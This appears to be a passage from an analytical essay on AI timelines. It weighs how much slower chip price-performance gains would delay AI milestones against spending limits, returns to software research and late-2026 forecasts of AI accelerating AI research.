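| Price-performance | 1.49 | 0.17 | 14% |
| Algorithms | 3 | 0.48 | 40% |
| Total | about 16 | 1.19 | 100% |

The uncertainty about algorithmic progress is larger than the contribution of cheaper chips. Epoch AI's 95 percent interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, or 0.72 to 0.26 orders of magnitude a year. That range is more than twice as wide as the 0.17 orders of magnitude a year that price-performance adds.

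### How much a hardware slowdown would delay AI

Suppose AI reaches some milestone after effective compute grows by three orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, with 0.15 orders of magnitude coming from improvements in price-performance, the milestone takes three years. Halving the growth in price-performance lowers total growth to 0.925 orders of magnitude a year, and the milestone takes about 3.2 years instead.

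| Case | Total growth per year | Wait | Wait with chips improving half as fast | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple example | 1.00 | 3.0 years | 3.2 years | 3 months |
| Current rates | 1.19 | 2.5 years | 2.7 years | 2 months |
| Algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast | 1.91 | 1.6 years | 1.6 years | 1 month |
| Spending stops growing | 0.65 | 4.6 years | 5.3 years | 8–9 months |
| Spending stops growing and algorithms improve half as fast | 0.41 | 7.3 years | 9.2 years | 2 years |

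At current rates, even a complete halt in price-performance improvement would cause a delay of only about five months. A treaty that stopped only hardware research, as some proposed limits would, would therefore have little effect on a milestone two or three years away. If spending had already stopped growing, the same halt would cause a delay of about 20 months, because cheaper chips would by then supply more than a quarter of the remaining growth.

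The last case matters because progress in algorithms depends partly on hardware. Researchers test their ideas on computers, so if their supply of computing grows more slowly, algorithmic progress will probably slow too. The calculation also changes only the rate of improvement. An event that stopped chip production, such as a war over Taiwan, would reduce how much computing was available at any price, and the delay could be far longer.

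### When spending levels off

Spending cannot keep growing 3.5-fold a year for long. If the largest training run now costs $1 billion and the limit is 1 percent of American output, or roughly $300 billion, spending reaches the limit in about four and a half years. If the run costs $5 billion, spending reaches it in a little over three years. Epoch AI expects the current trends to continue through 2030, which fits this calculation.

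Chip supply may become a limit first. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power used by the largest training runs is growing 5-fold. The largest run's share of new computing power therefore doubles every year. Starting from 2 percent, it could keep doubling for only five or six years before one run used all the new computing power.

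In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected AI progress to slow, before counting any help from AI itself, because training compute and the number of researchers would grow more slowly. But Ryan Carey had already estimated in 2018 that the spending boom would end within 3.5 to 10 years, and most of that period has passed without a halt.

A plateau in spending could also slow improvements in chips. If sales of AI chips stop growing, much of the funding for chip research will too, and in Bloom and colleagues' model, progress slows whenever research effort stops rising. Price-performance would then improve more slowly just as forecasts came to depend on it more.

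Cheaper production could offset some of this. Cotra's 8-fold gain came from companies spreading their research costs over more years, competing harder on price and making stable designs in larger numbers. An 8-fold gain equals about five years of progress at the current rate, but companies can make it only once. Nvidia's large profit margin leaves some room for such a gain, but the recent rise in memory prices makes it harder to achieve.

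### Whether software can improve without better hardware

Some researchers think AI could keep improving rapidly even if the supply of chips stopped growing. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what happens once AI can do all AI research. The computers that train such a system could run a huge number of copies of it. Better software would let the same computers run more copies, and those copies would improve the software further.

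Whether this speeds up or dies out depends on the returns to research, r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. To double the software, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. The number of AI researchers has meanwhile doubled. Each doubling therefore takes

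2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter, and if r is below 1 they get longer. In Forethought's example of acceleration, the first doubling takes two months and the next takes a month and a half. In its example of progress dying out, the second takes three months and the third takes four and a half.

Epoch AI estimated r for several kinds of software from past efficiency gains and the number of researchers. The last column applies the formula.

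| Software | Estimate of r | Time for each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) | 18% shorter |
| Learning by trial and error, measured by data needed | 1.6 | 23% shorter |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 39% shorter |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 6% shorter |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 19% longer |

Forethought gives the most weight to image recognition and says that Epoch AI's preliminary analysis of language models found returns at least as high. The central estimates mostly favor acceleration, but the range for image recognition includes values that rule it out. Estimates of the number of researchers are also as uncertain here as they were for chips.

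The most serious objection is that research also takes experiments, which need computing power. Suppose labor and experiments matter equally and the number of experiments is fixed. Doubling the number of AI researchers then raises research output by a factor of only √2, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. The doublings get shorter only if r is above 2. If r is 1.4, progress would slow down, with each doubling taking 16 percent longer than the last.

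Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more experiments. If that requirement fell as fast as the computation needed to run an AI researcher, the threshold would return to 1. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether small experiments can replace large ones. Training each new system also takes time. The AI Futures Project added training runs to its model in August 2026, and the forecast rate of progress after automation fell somewhat.

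Epoch AI's overview of its research, *AI software progress*, mentions another limit. Phil Trammell argued in July 2026 that millions of AI researchers might not be able to divide up their work and combine the results efficiently. The overview also includes an essay by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who consider the data on both sides shakier than most people realize and call for experiments. The estimates of r make a software-only acceleration plausible but are too uncertain to settle the question.

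### Whether AI will speed up chip design

AI could also speed up the hardware trend, and the same measure of returns gives this some support. In Bloom and colleagues' main estimate, transistor counts grew five times as fast as research, so r was about 5, higher than any of the software estimates. It has probably fallen since. If research still grows by 7 percent a year while logic density doubles only every seven years, r is about 1.4.

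Results can be slow even when returns are high, because new nodes and fabs take years. AI can test a software idea within days, but someone has to manufacture a chip before anyone can use it. AI is therefore likely to help with chip design sooner than with manufacturing. Help with design could still matter a great deal, since design, packaging and pricing account for most of the recent gain in price-performance.

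If AI tripled the growth rate of hardware price-performance from 0.17 to 0.52 orders of magnitude a year, a thousandfold increase in effective compute would take about two years, instead of two and a half at current rates. But new designs would take a year or more to reach data centers, so most of that gain would come too late to help. Faster hardware progress would matter more for a milestone ten years away.

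Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI would speed up hardware quickly because the energy efficiency of chips is already close to known physical limits. The AI Futures Project does not model the automation of hardware research, but some of its forecasters adjust for it by hand. Brendan Halstead caps the time AI could take to get from automating all coding to surpassing the best experts at nearly everything. He gives equal probability to a cap of two years, five years, ten years and no cap at all. This has a large effect on his slowest scenarios but little on his fastest ones, where AI reaches that level through software progress before new hardware can help.

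### Forecasts in late 2026

The leading forecasts have moved away from hardware trends and toward direct measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research. The largest recent change followed *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

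Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of overall AI progress if training compute grows at its usual rate. Algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Because researchers also need computing for experiments, their work would have to speed up by roughly the square of that. After allowing for uncertainties and for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra puts the required speedup at about 10-fold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12-fold.

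The agreement is striking, but people often overestimate how much a tool helps them. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the main conclusion.

| Forecast | Date | Role of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| GATE, Epoch AI's model, with median settings | AGI in 2034 | Large: AGI arrives at a set amount of effective compute |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Full automation of coding in 2032 | Moderate: training compute is an input, but software supplies most progress in most runs |
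| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researcher better than the best people, likely in 2027 | Small: the simple methods extend research measures, not chip trends |
| Cotra, November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year, by naive extrapolation | Small: algorithms provide the acceleration |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Such an AI researcher in 2027 a little less likely than not | No stated weight |

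Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define their milestone as the point when a company would rather rely on AIs alone to do research than on the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but worries that some people are overreacting. He would be surprised if nothing close to the milestone existed by the end of 2028.

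These changes in forecasts had almost nothing to do with chips. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's median date for full automation of coding was mid-2032. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the date for automated coding about a year and a half earlier. In November 2026, he and his co-authors all expected a more demanding milestone in 2027, though price-performance had not changed by a comparable amount.

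Forecasts that don't rely on hardware have also made large errors, recently by predicting slower progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that experienced forecasters of world events had underestimated AI the most. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a January prediction that by the end of the year, AI would complete about half of software tasks that take an expert 24 hours. By March, one model could already complete about half of tasks that take about 12 hours, although the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours.

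The 2027 forecasts may be wrong even though earlier forecasts underestimated progress. They extrapolate from a few months of faster progress, and a small error in the rate of acceleration would change the dates substantially. If they are several years too early, AI companies could reach the limits of their spending before the milestone, and the price of computing would again strongly affect when it is reached.
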